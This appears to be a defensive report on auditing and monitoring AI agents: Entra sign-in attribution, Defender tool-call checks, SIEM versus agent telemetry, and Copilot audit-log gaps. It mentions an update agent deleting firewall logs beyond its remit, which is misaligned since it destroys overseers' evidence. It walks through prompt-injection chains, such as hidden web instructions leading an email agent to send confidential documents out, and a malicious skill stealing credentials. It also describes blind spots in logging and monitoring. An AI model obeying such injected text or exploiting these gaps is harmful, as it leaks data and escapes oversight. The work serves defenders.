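Payroll Helper could also have read the file under its own identity, using its own permissions rather than Lindqvist's. Graeber found no single field in Entra that shows which arrangement an agent used. He worked it out from which table held the sign-in and from two fields in the entry.

| Arrangement | Sign-in table | agentType | agentSubjectType | Identities in the entry |
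|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts as itself | AADServicePrincipalSignInLogs | agenticAppInstance | Not needed | The agent |
| The agent uses a user account of its own | AADNonInteractiveUserSignInLogs | agenticAppInstance | agentIDuser | The agent and its user account |
| The agent acts for a person | AADNonInteractiveUserSignInLogs | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic | The agent and the person |

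In the agentSubjectType field, the value notAgentic means that the agent was acting for somebody who is not an agent, in this case Lindqvist. An analyst could easily misread it as meaning that no agent was involved, and so discard the sign-ins in which agents used people's authority.

An agent with a user account can look even more like an employee, because Microsoft logs the creation of its account as "Add user", the same as for a person. The agentType property should tell them apart, but a program that fetches audit entries through Graph receives the value for these agent accounts only if each request includes an extra line.

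The choice of identity also changes what the agent is allowed to do. When Payroll Helper acts for Lindqvist, it can't read files that she can't. When it acts as itself, only its own permissions apply, so it could read a file for a colleague who isn't allowed to open it. The file store would record an authorised read by Payroll Helper, and the colleague's name would be in the agent's own records, if the company kept them. The auditor would need to find out who asked for the file as well as whether the agent was allowed to read it.

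When an agent uses delegated authority to act for a person, Entra's access policies, which can block a sign-in that looks risky, apply to that person. A policy aimed at the agent's identity does not cover this traffic, according to Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. If a company suspected Payroll Helper and blocked it with such a policy, the agent might therefore still be able to read files for Lindqvist.

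### How Datadog separates human and agent identities

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had the same attribution problem with agents that its teams built for internal work. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, recommends a trace that connects three identities: whoever started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service checked. The article, written by a product marketer, an engineering manager and a technical writer, presents the company's own product, AI Guard, and doesn't say how many incidents it found, but its description of the records is still useful.

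For Lindqvist's file, those identities would differ as follows.

| How the file was read | Who started the work | Which agent asked for the file | Whose account the file store checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist opened it herself | Lindqvist | None | Lindqvist's |
| An agent used her credentials directly | Lindqvist | Payroll Helper | Lindqvist's |
| An agent acted for her through Agent ID | Lindqvist | Payroll Helper | Lindqvist's, with the agent's identifier alongside |
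| An agent acted as itself | Lindqvist | Payroll Helper | Payroll Helper's |

The file store has only the information in the last column, so its log would look the same for the top two rows. Microsoft's Agent ID distinguishes them by adding the agent's identifier to the access token. Datadog's method puts all three identities in the trace, which also covers the bottom row, where the file store has no record of Lindqvist. But the trace depends on the software that writes it, so if an agent runs outside that software, the company has only the file store's log.

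Records can attribute actions to someone who didn't request them. Datadog's researchers found that settings in a software project could make a coding agent run code from that project after a developer opened it but before they typed a prompt or approved a command. If the code used credentials on the developer's machine, other services could record its actions as the developer's own.

Levine and colleagues also flag sessions that contain both a prompt that seems to ask for data theft and a tool result with credentials or certain personal data. They excluded ordinary email addresses because these turned up in routine work. A match alone doesn't prove that anything left the company, so an investigator also needs an event such as a reply that revealed the data or a request that sent it to an unauthorised address.

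### Which agents the records cover

Payroll Helper's records exist only because the agent is registered with Agent 365. According to LevelBlue, agents built with Copilot Studio and Microsoft's other tools register their identities and send telemetry automatically. Other agents need extra work before they do the same.

| Kind of agent | What brings it into the records | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
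| Built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry or Copilot's Agent Builder | Registration through Microsoft's own tools | Agent 365 is on general release; Microsoft's documentation marks Defender's protection of agents as a preview |
| Custom agents from other developers | The developer adds Microsoft's software kit, the Agent 365 SDK | Defender's integration entered preview in April |
| Agents on platforms such as Salesforce, Google Vertex AI or Databricks | An administrator connects the platform, with no change to the agent's code | Agent IDs for these platforms are in preview, with the rollout due to finish in December |
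| Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Copilot app | Defender uses hooks on the device | Preview, and only in Defender's Beta channel |
| Other agents on managed computers | Defender searches the device for agents it recognises | Preview |

An agent can be on the register without detailed records of its activity. For agents on connected platforms, Microsoft promises records of the owner, origin and tools, but only some platforms also supply records of what people asked the agent and what it did. If Payroll Helper ran on a platform that didn't supply these, the auditor could identify it but would have no tool call to match with the file read.

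Defender also discovers more types of local agent than it can monitor in detail. Microsoft reports that it can find more than 20 types on managed Windows and macOS computers, but that its runtime protection covers only popular coding agents. This protection relies on hooks, like those Beacon uses for Cursor. Appel explains that security software can use hooks to inspect an action before it continues. For agents without hooks, Defender can inspect network requests, though Scalzi notes that an administrator has to turn this on with a separate script. He advises trying the settings on a few devices first.

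An agent that a developer runs on a personal laptop with the developer's own password may appear in none of these places. The file store would record only the developer's name. Datadog had some success in finding unapproved agents by looking for software that contacts model providers. It found agents and other AI applications at the company that bypassed its approved gateway by sending requests straight to providers such as OpenAI. An inventory built from the gateway's traffic would have missed them.

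Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and other Office applications, is missing from Defender's list for a different reason. Scalzi explains that Microsoft operates Copilot itself, whereas the list covers agents that customers build or bring in. Purview audits Copilot's activity, and a separate connector can copy those records into a Sentinel table called CopilotActivity. If Lindqvist had asked Copilot instead of Payroll Helper, an auditor who searched only Defender's agent records could have concluded that no AI had touched the file. The auditor would have to look in Purview, whose Copilot records have also had gaps. However, an agent that a colleague built on Copilot with Agent Builder would be on Defender's list.

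### Checks before a tool call runs

In Copilot Studio, Defender also checks each tool call and decides whether to allow or block it, and the agent's software waits for that decision before running the tool (Microsoft, 2026). Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent account of the feature, reports that the feature also logs all of the agents' outbound tool calls in Purview.

Agents outside Copilot Studio can get the same kind of check at the Agent 365 tooling gateway, which sits between agents and their tools. For a custom agent, the software kit provides discovery and detection, but blocking requires the gateway, according to a Microsoft release note that appears in Devicebase's *(Preview) Microsoft Defender now integrates with Microsoft Agent 365* (2026). Trent points out that the gateway checks only tool calls that go through Microsoft's own Work IQ tools or through MCP tools that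 the customer has registered. If Payroll Helper could reach the same file by an unregistered route, the check wouldn't apply.

Microsoft says that on laptops, Defender inspects the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs and the tool's response. Inspecting the response can help catch prompt injection in a web page that the agent has fetched, as in Microsoft's hypothetical case of the email and research agents.

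The settings determine whether a suspicious call is blocked. The default rule that Scalzi found only audits, so it records suspicious calls but lets them proceed. He recommends adding a rule that blocks such calls for all agents. A false alarm under that rule would interrupt someone's work, and neither Scalzi nor Microsoft gives a false alarm rate.

An investigator has to know where to look for records of a blocked call. When Defender stops a call in Copilot Studio, the user sees a notice and an alert appears in Defender. But Microsoft cautions that if the Microsoft 365 connector is off, Defender still blocks calls but shows no alerts. For agents that use the gateway, the results of these rules moved from the old alerts to a table called BehaviorInfo, and Microsoft told customers to switch to it by 1 July. A team that watched only the alert queue after that date could miss those results.

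A blocked call also looks like a missing log entry in the joined data until the auditor finds the record of the block. If Defender had stopped Payroll Helper's request, the auditor would have found a tool call with no matching entry in the file store's log. Trent argues in *Runtime Protection for Agents* that without detailed records of the agent's activity, a team can stop individual bad actions but will struggle to reconstruct the attack they belonged to.

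A check on tool calls can't stop something that happens before the model makes one. Datadog's researchers analysed a malicious "skill", an add-on for Claude Code, and reproduced its behaviour in a controlled test. While Claude Code was still preparing the text for the model, the skill ran a command that sent a login credential to the attacker. The model then received the text and refused to run the skill. An investigator with only the model's inputs and outputs would have seen a successful refusal, although the credential had already been stolen.

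## The same attack in conventional and in agent monitoring

In other attacks, the ordinary logs look normal, and the evidence is in the text that passes between agents. Microsoft's *Observability for AI systems* describes a hypothetical case in which a research agent passes hidden instructions from a web page to an email agent, which trusts them and forwards confidential documents to outsiders.

Microsoft's post argues that without records of how the software assembled each agent's context, there is no way to detect the compromise or reconstruct what happened. But the post compares agent telemetry with health metrics such as uptime, response time and error counts. Engineers use those metrics to keep services running, so unsurprisingly a theft doesn't show up in them. Comparing agent telemetry with a SIEM would test the argument harder, because security teams fill a SIEM with the logs they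 use to look for thefts.

### What each set of records would hold

Suppose the company sends the logs of its directory, web gateway, file store and mail server to a SIEM. Suppose also that each agent has its own account and that the company stores the full text of agent runs, which many companies don't.

| Event | Ordinary logs in the SIEM | What agent telemetry adds | What neither shows |
|---|---|---|---|
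| The email agent signs in | Account, time, network address, result | The request that started the work, and a conversation identifier | Whether the person who made the request would have agreed to share any documents |
| The email agent asks the research agent for help | Often nothing; at most a connection between two servers | The text of the request and both agents' identifiers | Why the model worded the request as it did |
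| The research agent fetches the page | Account, web address, time, size of the reply | The retrieved text, its source and the tool call's arguments | Who wrote the hidden instructions |
| The research agent passes the text back | Often nothing | The text that the email agent received, and any note of where it came from | Why the research agent's model didn't leave the instructions out |
| The email agent reads the documents | Account, file names, time, perhaps sensitivity labels | The tool call, and the model context before it | Whether the hidden text caused the model to ask for these files |
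| The email agent sends the documents | Sender, recipients, subject, time | The tool call's arguments, and what the agent told its user afterwards | What the recipients did with the documents |

The ordinary logs cover four of the six events well, and each of the four looks like routine work. The logs are weakest on the two messages between the agents, the second of which carried the attacker's text into the email agent's context. If both agents run inside one program, their messages never cross the network, so a firewall cannot log them.

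With the telemetry, an investigator could search for the hidden text and list every later model call that included it. Microsoft says this detail helps a team tell an exploited trust boundary from a model error. If the email agent had sent the documents to the wrong address with no outside instructions in its context, the company would have a model error to fix.

The record of where the text came from is easy to lose. If the research agent summarised the page instead of passing it on whole, the email agent's records might list the research agent as the source, and the investigator would then also need the research agent's transcript.

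Microsoft also writes that logs of prompts and responses can reveal the exact moment when an agent starts to obey an attacker. The logs can show the first tool call that the user's request doesn't explain. An investigator would have to run the agent repeatedly with and without the hidden text to find out whether the text caused that call.

### Would a SIEM miss it?

Many companies already run data loss prevention software, which checks outgoing messages and files against rules about sensitive content. In a sample rule from Microsoft, the software blocks any email labelled "highly confidential" unless the recipient's address belongs to the company's own domain. The sample covers the full directory, so it should also apply to an agent with a mailbox there and, if it worked as written, would stop the documents from leaving. Microsoft says Sentinel's alert format accepts alerts from data loss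 prevention tools, so the SIEM could receive an alert about the email agent without any agent telemetry.

Whether the rule fires depends on how the company has prepared. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Purview DLP Blocks Sharing Files with Specific Domains or Users* (2026) explains that a similar rule for shared files needs one condition specifying that the content is going outside the organisation, and another identifying the content by a sensitivity label, a known type of sensitive information, or a classifier the company has trained to recognise it. A merger plan might pass if nobody had labelled it and it matched no known type.

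Exceptions create more gaps. In a Microsoft forum post, *DLP Exception for outside my organisation*, Steven_Turnbull (2023) asked how to let labelled content move between his company's two domains while blocking everyone else. Companies often need such exceptions, but each one adds destinations that the rule no longer checks. A rule about outside addresses would also miss documents that the agent sent to a colleague who wasn't allowed to see them.

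If the rule does fire, the alert can show the file, the sender and the recipient, but not why the email agent sent the file. The agent may have followed hidden instructions, made a mistake or done what its user asked, or someone may have stolen its credentials. The alert could look the same in all four cases. Microsoft's sample rule also shows the sender a pop-up message in Outlook, which gives an employee the chance to notice a mistake, but when an agent sends mail through a tool call, nobody is at the screen to read the message.

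The analyst could try to work backwards from the alert using the ordinary logs. The alert names the email agent's account, but the research agent fetched the page, so the analyst first has to discover that a second agent was involved. If the research agent had opened 30 pages in the half hour before the email, the gateway's log would list their addresses but not their text, and the relevant page might have changed by the time the analyst opened it.

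A wrong guess about the cause leads to the wrong repair. If the analyst suspects stolen credentials and replaces them, the email agent will resume work with new ones. The page will still be on the web, the email agent will still trust whatever the research agent passes back, and the document might have no label next time.

Microsoft's claim that the company would have no way to detect the compromise is therefore too strong if "the compromise" includes the loss of the documents. A company with good labels and a suitable rule could detect or prevent that loss. The claim about reconstruction is sounder, because the ordinary logs don't contain the text that passed between the agents. Agent telemetry wouldn't have raised an alert by itself either, since somebody would have had to write a rule for it or read the transcript.

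### How the two kinds of monitoring differ

A SIEM starts from single events. For example, Microsoft's *The Advanced Security Information Model (ASIM) Network Session normalization schema reference* describes a type of record in Sentinel that covers network connections and sessions reported by firewalls, routers and operating systems. Agent monitoring has to take the whole run as its unit, because the software builds each step's input from the results of earlier steps. Microsoft contrasts this with conventional services, whose inputs have a fixed format. A program can easily check whether a date field contains a date, but checking whether a paragraph on a web page contains a command to an agent is much harder.

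The log-in rule described earlier covered about ten minutes, but for agents Microsoft recommends linking records over the whole period for which the system keeps memory. If the email agent saves notes between conversations, text it received on Monday could affect an email on Thursday, and an identifier that covers only one conversation wouldn't connect them. Harm can also build up within a conversation. Microsoft's example is Crescendo, an attack in which a series of harmless-looking messages leads the model to produce something it should have refused. A rule that checked messages one at a time could miss it.

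Most ordinary log entries record one account. In the two-agent case, one account opened the web page and the email agent's account sent the documents, so searching for everything the email agent's account did would miss the start of the attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from four other countries, gives a related example. A company lets a procurement agent use its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent, which delays detection. Attributing each action to the correct account wouldn't help here, since the agent's account did perform them.

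The detection methods overlap. A security team could write a fixed rule that raises an alert when a conversation includes text from the web and the agent then emails an outside address. That rule would catch the two-agent attack, but it would also raise an alert whenever an agent looked up a customer's question online and replied by email. Limiting the rule to confidential documents would reduce false alarms, but the team would again depend on labels. Microsoft recommends behavioural baselines for tool calls, retrieval volumes and token use, though one web page and one email might not differ much from any of them.

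Some agent monitoring methods have no close equivalent in a SIEM. Microsoft's definition of AI observability includes evaluation, which means scoring whether an agent's answers are supported by their sources and whether it used its tools correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends software that flags differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. In the two-agent case, such software might catch an email agent that told its user it was only summarising research while it sent out documents. It might miss an agent that stated no intentions, or one whose stated intentions changed along with its instructions.

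Agent records can also be much larger. The directorate warns that long reasoning and large amounts of context make logs bulky, and that the data is often repetitive. Much of the repetition comes from the loop in which the agent runs. If the first model call contains c tokens, each later call adds a tokens, and the software logs the full context of all n calls, the log contains this many tokens:

n × c + a × n(n − 1) / 2

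If an agent's context starts at 4,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 with each call, logging the full context every time produces 270,000 tokens over 20 calls. That is almost 12 times the 23,000 tokens in the final context. At 40 calls the log reaches 940,000 tokens, about three and a half times as much. Storing only the new text at each step would avoid most of this repetition, but an investigator would then have to rebuild the context of each call. The rebuilt version would be wrong if the software had shortened or reordered the conversation without logging the change.

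Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions*, a guide to the logs of one of its agents, rates the typical volume of model calls, tool calls and chat responses as "High". Companies often pay for a SIEM by the amount of data it processes, so they have a reason to leave out the text they would need to reconstruct an attack.

Each kind of record is good evidence for different facts. The mail server's log is strong evidence that the documents left, because the server writes it independently of the agent. Agent telemetry is better evidence of what the model had read beforehand, but it comes from the software that runs the agent, so a fault or intrusion there can affect both the agent and its records. The directorate therefore recommends keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. Ordinary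 logs need the same protection. In another of the directorate's examples, an update agent with overly broad permissions deletes firewall logs because a user outside the IT team asked it to clean them up.

An agent, unlike a correlation rule, may respond differently to the same input a second time, so even a complete transcript doesn't show how likely the agent was to act as it did.

### Does agent telemetry need a separate system?

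The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, argues for a telemetry system dedicated to agents, while Microsoft thinks companies can mostly extend established practice. Vendors such as Securonix are adding agent detection to the SIEMs they already sell. Part of this disagreement comes from treating what to record and where to keep it as one question. The two-agent case shows that companies need new kinds of records, but not that they need a new place to store them.

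The best argument for a dedicated system is that common log formats lack fields for some of the most useful facts. One such format is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which many security products share and which VentureBeat's *OCSF explained* describes as routine infrastructure across the industry. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has worked out how to record agents' activity in this format.

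In one example from OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, an agent looks up a customer in a database. The record lists the agent in the user field, with the type "AI Agent", and the database server in the service field. A SIEM could therefore use its normal searches to find which services the agent used. But the tool's arguments, the agent's stated reason and the identifier for the conversation turn go under "unmapped", which holds data that has no place in the common format. An analyst can still search that data, but only by OWASP's own labels. When one agent passes a task to another, standard fields record both agents and the trace, but the stated reason is again unmapped.

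This gap may shrink, because a development version of OCSF, 1.9.0, has attributes for model operations, retrieval and agents, according to lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a generated copy of the schema.

Sentinel's common format for agent events goes further. Microsoft lists the columns of its table, several of which would help with the two-agent case.

| What the investigator wants to know | Dedicated column in Sentinel's agent-event table |
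|---|---|
| Which agent contacted which other agent | SrcAgentId and TargetAgentId |
| Which user was involved | ActorUserId |
| Which conversation the event belongs to | EventSessionId |
| Which tool the agent used | ToolName |
| What reasoning text the agent's software supplied | EventThoughtProcessDetails |
| Which sampling settings applied | EventRequestTemperature and EventRequestSeed |
| Where a piece of retrieved text came from | None |
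| How far the company trusted that source | None |
| Which agents came earlier in a longer chain of delegation | None |

The last three rows include the source and trust level of each input, which Microsoft, in its post, advises companies to record. A company could put them in a general-purpose column, AdditionalFields, but would have to invent its own labels. The text of the web page is more likely to reach a standard field, because Microsoft documents another table with columns for tool-call arguments and results.

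A column can also be empty. According to Microsoft, the agent-event format requires only general fields, such as the start time and the name of the product that produced the event, so an entry can follow the format without identifying the agent, the user or the tool. The format is at version 0.1.0 and has no fixed list of event types, because Microsoft considers this area too changeable for one. A rule that depends on event types may therefore need a different version for each agent product.

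These gaps support the alliance's case for designing agent records separately, but a separate system that held only those records would be worse for the investigation, because it could contain the hidden instructions and the request to send the email without showing whether the mail server delivered it. The alliance's related AI Risk Observatory was at an early stage when Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) covered it in May. The observatory's listed areas of work included coordinating reports of vulnerabilities specific to agents, which could help companies learn about flaws in agent products but wouldn't tell them what their own email agent had done.

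Microsoft is right that the basic methods carry over to agents. A trace works much as it does for other software, and a SIEM can apply the rule about web text followed by an outside email once it has the right fields. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise advises companies to handle AI security within their existing frameworks, because agents run on ordinary software and networks. But it also warns that the standards are immature and that logging in one place rarely gives full visibility.

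Extending those methods takes more work than the post's phrase "simply expanded" suggests. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* lists the drawbacks: tools and conventions keep changing, standard logging can require a company-wide effort, and somebody has to keep maintaining it. The work also costs more for companies that have chosen a SIEM other than Microsoft's Sentinel. A post listed on Microsoft's *owasp api top 10*, a topic page on its community site, argues that these companies have to forward logs out of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, write custom parsers and pay for the data transfer. This post promotes Sentinel, but a company that set up a separate agent system outside Azure could expect many of the same costs.

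Securonix argues that analysts should investigate agents in the same place as everything else. Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection* lists features that detect abnormal agent activity, risky tool calls and unusual prompts. Simon Hunt, the company's chief product officer, says analysts need to know what an agent touched and why it acted. Having both answers in one investigation would save the analyst in the two-agent case from discovering the research agent by chance. But the announcement doesn't give detection or false alarm rates, or explain how the product would establish why an agent acted. Adding detection to a SIEM also can't supply text that the company using it never recorded.

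Securonix also says its data software can cut SIEM costs by 30 to 50 percent by analysing only security-relevant data and sending the rest to cheaper storage. For agents, it is hard to tell in advance which data will be relevant. The page with the hidden instructions would have looked like any other search result until the email agent sent the documents. An investigator could still find the page afterwards if it had been kept in the cheaper storage, but a rule that ran only on the selected data might not have fired in time.

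A sensible compromise is to keep alerts and basic facts about each step in the SIEM and the full text in a more restricted store, with the same conversation identifier in both. Most SIEM users then can't see people's correspondence, and the SIEM has less data to process. Microsoft favours extending existing practice, but its own design is close to this and uses specialised tools for part of the job. The company recommends tracing agents in Foundry and Application Insights, keeping audit logs in Purview, and combining the signals in Sentinel to detect misuse.

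Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it can test the records before relying on them. Microsoft recommends security tests that check whether protections detect hidden instructions and whether a team can fully reconstruct an agent run from the logs. It suggests that a system may not be ready for production if the team can't. A company could stage the two-agent case with harmless text and dummy documents, then ask an analyst who hadn't seen the test to find the page. If the analyst got no further than the outgoing email, the company would know which records to add.

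## Missing entries in Microsoft's Copilot audit records

Staged tests can also reveal gaps in a record that a company already relies on. In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, was testing a product feature that used the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the Office assistant. He noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened the file. Korman's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, published by Pistachio, describes the defect and how Microsoft handled it.

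### What a correct record contains

Whenever someone uses Copilot, Microsoft writes an audit record that investigators can search in Purview. According to Microsoft, the record identifies the user, the time and the application. A field called AccessedResources lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot used for its answer.

Korman describes the defect as an empty log, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that the audit event existed but omitted the file's name. If the second description is right, and Lindqvist had asked Copilot about the file payroll-march, a correct record and a defective one would have looked roughly like this.

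| Contents | Correct record | Defective record |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | Lindqvist, 10:05 | Lindqvist, 10:05 |
| Application | Word | Word |
| Messages | Identifiers of one prompt and one answer | Identifiers of one prompt and one answer |
| File name and location | payroll-march, in the payroll team's folder | Missing |
| What Copilot did with the file | Read it successfully | Missing |
| Sensitivity label | Identifier of "Confidential: payroll" | Missing |

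The defective record looks normal. Copilot would presumably leave a similar one if Lindqvist asked it to write a birthday greeting, which requires no files.

When Payroll Helper read the same file in the earlier example, the auditor could compare the agent's tool call with the file store's own entry. Copilot's reads don't allow this comparison because, as Korman notes, they appear only as Copilot interactions and not as ordinary file accesses. He considers this correct because the user never opened the file directly. But it means that when the Copilot record lacked the file's name, the audit log had no other entry for the read.

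### What the log omits by design

For each message, a correct record contains an identifier, a marker showing whether it is a prompt or an answer, and a marker for attempts to get round the model's safety rules. It still doesn't include the text of Lindqvist's question or Copilot's answer. A Microsoft training page says the logs include "prompts submitted to Copilot", which a reader could easily take to mean the text.

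Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from a SIEM vendor, explains that Microsoft deliberately leaves out the text of questions and answers. Logging it would create privacy risks, and an attacker who took over one administrator's account could collect the text for a whole company. Investigators with special permissions can get the text through Purview's eDiscovery tool, which companies use to find documents for legal cases.

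Office 365 IT Pros reported that its author also found compliance records of Copilot interactions in his own mailbox, containing Copilot's answers in encoded form and lists of the files it had consulted. These could help an auditor who suspects a gap. If Lindqvist's audit record named no file but Copilot's answer gave the company's overtime costs for March, Copilot must have got the figures from somewhere, but the auditor couldn't necessarily tell which file they came from. It is also unclear whether the compliance records listed files before the fix, because the site noted that Microsoft seemed to have changed their contents.

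Complete records can create legal risk. Office 365 IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if a record shows Copilot opened a file, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly while looking for something else. AccessedResources lists what Copilot used, but not how much each file contributed to the answer, so even a complete list doesn't show why Copilot answered as it did.

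### From report to fix

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on 4 July 2025. Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" three days later, and Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th. Office 365 IT Pros tested Copilot after he published and found that the audit record named the files again.

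The defect was probably much older than his report. *AI assistant*, an article on the German technology news site heise, says that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, drew attention to the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Nobody has published a count of the affected records. Korman argues that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August probably has an incomplete log, because he came across the gap by accident. His experience shows that the gap could occur in ordinary use, but not how often it did. Later coverage adds little on this point. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* lists only Korman's article as a source, and its summary includes the word "reportedly". Still, there is little doubt that the flaw was real, since Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it.

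### Whether Microsoft should have told customers

On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to disclose the problem. It had also decided not to issue a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft first explained that it issues CVEs for fixes that require customers to act, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically.

Korman replied by citing Microsoft's policy in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which promises CVEs for critical flaws in the company's cloud services even if customers don't have to do anything. Microsoft answered that it had classified this flaw as "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this second explanation is consistent with the policy, though he disagrees with the policy.

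There is a reasonable case for Microsoft's decision. It fixed the flaw within about six weeks of Korman's report, and no customer had to install anything. Microsoft also recognises in its policy that some customers don't want to spend time on CVEs that require no action from them. The CVE programme's rules say that companies "should", but do not oblige them to, disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires action or a risk assessment by others.

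But the fix only prevented new gaps. Suppose Lindqvist's company had investigated an employee who left for a competitor in June 2025 and cleared him because the log showed no access to the customer list. After learning of the defect, the company would have had reason to look again. Microsoft couldn't have made that risk assessment for the company. Korman raises a similar concern about American healthcare organisations that rely on the log to meet legal requirements for protecting patient data.

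Microsoft could have published a CVE without troubling uninterested customers, because its list of flaws has a column showing whether customers need to act. In June 2026 it published *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) for a different flaw that it had already fixed, and gave "further transparency" as the purpose. Microsoft's policy allowed it not to issue a CVE for the Copilot defect, but its decision not to tell customers at all is harder to defend, since even a short notice with the affected dates would have helped them decide which old investigations to reopen.

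### Changes to agents that left no entry

Weeks after the Copilot fix, Datadog's researchers found gaps in the records of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The gaps were in the records of changes people make to an agent, such as giving colleagues access to it. Microsoft says these changes can affect security and the agent's behaviour, and it publishes a list of the ones it logs.

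Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a test in which researchers created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours in case the entries were late, then compared the log with Microsoft's list. Four kinds of change were missing from the log.

| Change | What its entry would help establish | Results of Datadog's retests |
|---|---|---|
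| Authentication settings | Whether users had to sign in | Logged in October 2025, inconsistently afterwards |
| Application Insights settings | Whether the company was keeping a detailed log of the agent's conversations | Logged in October 2025, inconsistently afterwards |
| Sharing | Who gave colleagues access, and when | Logged in October 2025, no later problem reported |
| Publishing | When a new version went into use | Logged in October 2025, no later problem reported |

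The second row can affect other evidence. If an investigator finds no conversations for a particular week, nobody may have used the agent, or someone may have turned off its conversation log. The audit entry for the settings change should distinguish the two cases, but if that entry is missing, it looks as though nobody used the agent.

Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025. Microsoft reproduced them, rated the problem "important" and repaired the logging by early October. In November, Datadog found that two of the four kinds of change had stopped appearing. Microsoft promised another fix for mid-January. After that, one of the two appeared only some of the time. On 2 March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. In an article published eight days later, Datadog said the two were still not appearing consistently and reported no further fix.

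Some of the missing entries may have been in the log under other names. *Copilot Studio Auditing* (sachinajjaplar, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community forum, reports one user's test in which the log showed an icon update after a change to an agent's authentication settings. Microsoft hasn't confirmed the result there. Event names also differ between documents. Datadog calls the Application Insights event "BotUpdateOperation-BotAppInsightsUpdate", whereas Microsoft lists it as "BotAppInsightsUpdate". A detection rule that matches only one exact name could miss the change even if the log contains it.

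For the period when all four were missing, Datadog suggests searching for sign-ins to Copilot Studio and other general activity there. These records can show that someone was working in Copilot Studio on a certain afternoon, but not what they changed. An investigator could also compare snapshots of the agent's settings from before and after that afternoon, if the company kept them. Together, the records and snapshots might show what changed and who probably changed it, though several people may have been working on agents at the time.

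Microsoft (2025) later announced that from late October it would also log agent-management actions in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, such as deploying an agent. But in a practitioner's test for Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), those actions appeared in the log only for agents built with Copilot Studio.

### Comparing two logs

Korman and Datadog's researchers could recognise the gaps because they knew what they had just done. An investigator who arrives a month later doesn't know what was done. If the log has no entry for a file, the investigator can't tell from the log alone whether nobody read the file or the software failed to record the read.

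Numbering log entries helps detect some losses. If a log jumps from entry 41 to entry 43, entry 42 was probably lost or deleted. But numbering can't reveal an event the software never recorded or a field it left empty, as in the Copilot records.

Entries can also go missing on the way to a company's SIEM. SANS, a security training organisation, warns in *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) that Copilot's audit activity disappears from the collected logs without notice if a subscription to one of Microsoft's feeds lapses. It also says that one standard table of Microsoft 365 activity covers only about 40 percent of the audit log by default, with no sign that the rest is missing. An analyst should therefore check the original log before concluding that an event never happened.

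A second record written by a different system is a better check. Suppose the developers of Payroll Helper have added a request identifier to its tool-call log, and the file store records the same identifier. The auditor can then compare the two logs.

| Request | Agent's log | File store's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| R310 | Asked for payroll-march, 09:30:12 | Delivered payroll-march, 09:30:13 | The agent read the file |
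| R311 | Asked for payroll-april, 09:41:05 | No entry | The request failed or security software blocked it; or the file store didn't log the read |
| R312 | No entry | Delivered redundancy-plan, 09:52:40 | The agent's log missed a read; or someone else used the agent's credentials |
| None | No entry | No entry | Nothing happened; or both logs missed it |

With only the agent's log, the auditor would not have known about R312. The comparison gives the auditor something to investigate, starting with the sign-in behind the request, though it doesn't explain what happened. A second record also helps if a person or an agent has altered the first.

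Comparing the logs over a longer period gives an estimate of how complete each one is. Suppose that over a month, after the auditor has set aside failed and blocked requests, the agent's log contains 180 file reads, the file store's log contains 190, and 171 appear in both. The agent's log therefore includes 171 of the file store's 190 reads, or 90 percent. The file store's log includes 171 of the agent's 180, or 95 percent. If each log misses reads at random and independently of the other, the estimated total is:

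180 × 190 / 171 = 200

The two logs together contain 199 different reads (180 + 190 − 171), so the auditor would expect about one read to be missing from both.

This estimate fails if both logs miss the same reads for the same reason, such as a fault in a program they both depend on. It also fails if someone chooses which reads go unrecorded. Korman found that a user could deliberately cause the Copilot gap, so the reads a company most wanted to find could have been the most likely to be missing.

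Companies have fewer options with Copilot, because Microsoft runs it and writes its records. A company can at least use a test account to ask Copilot about a dummy file every day, and raise an alert if the audit log doesn't list the file. This test would catch a general failure, but it could miss a defect that affects only some requests.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on keeping logs apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Lindqvist's question about a payroll file wouldn't normally make Copilot high-risk, but an agent that her company used to rank job applicants would probably be high-risk.

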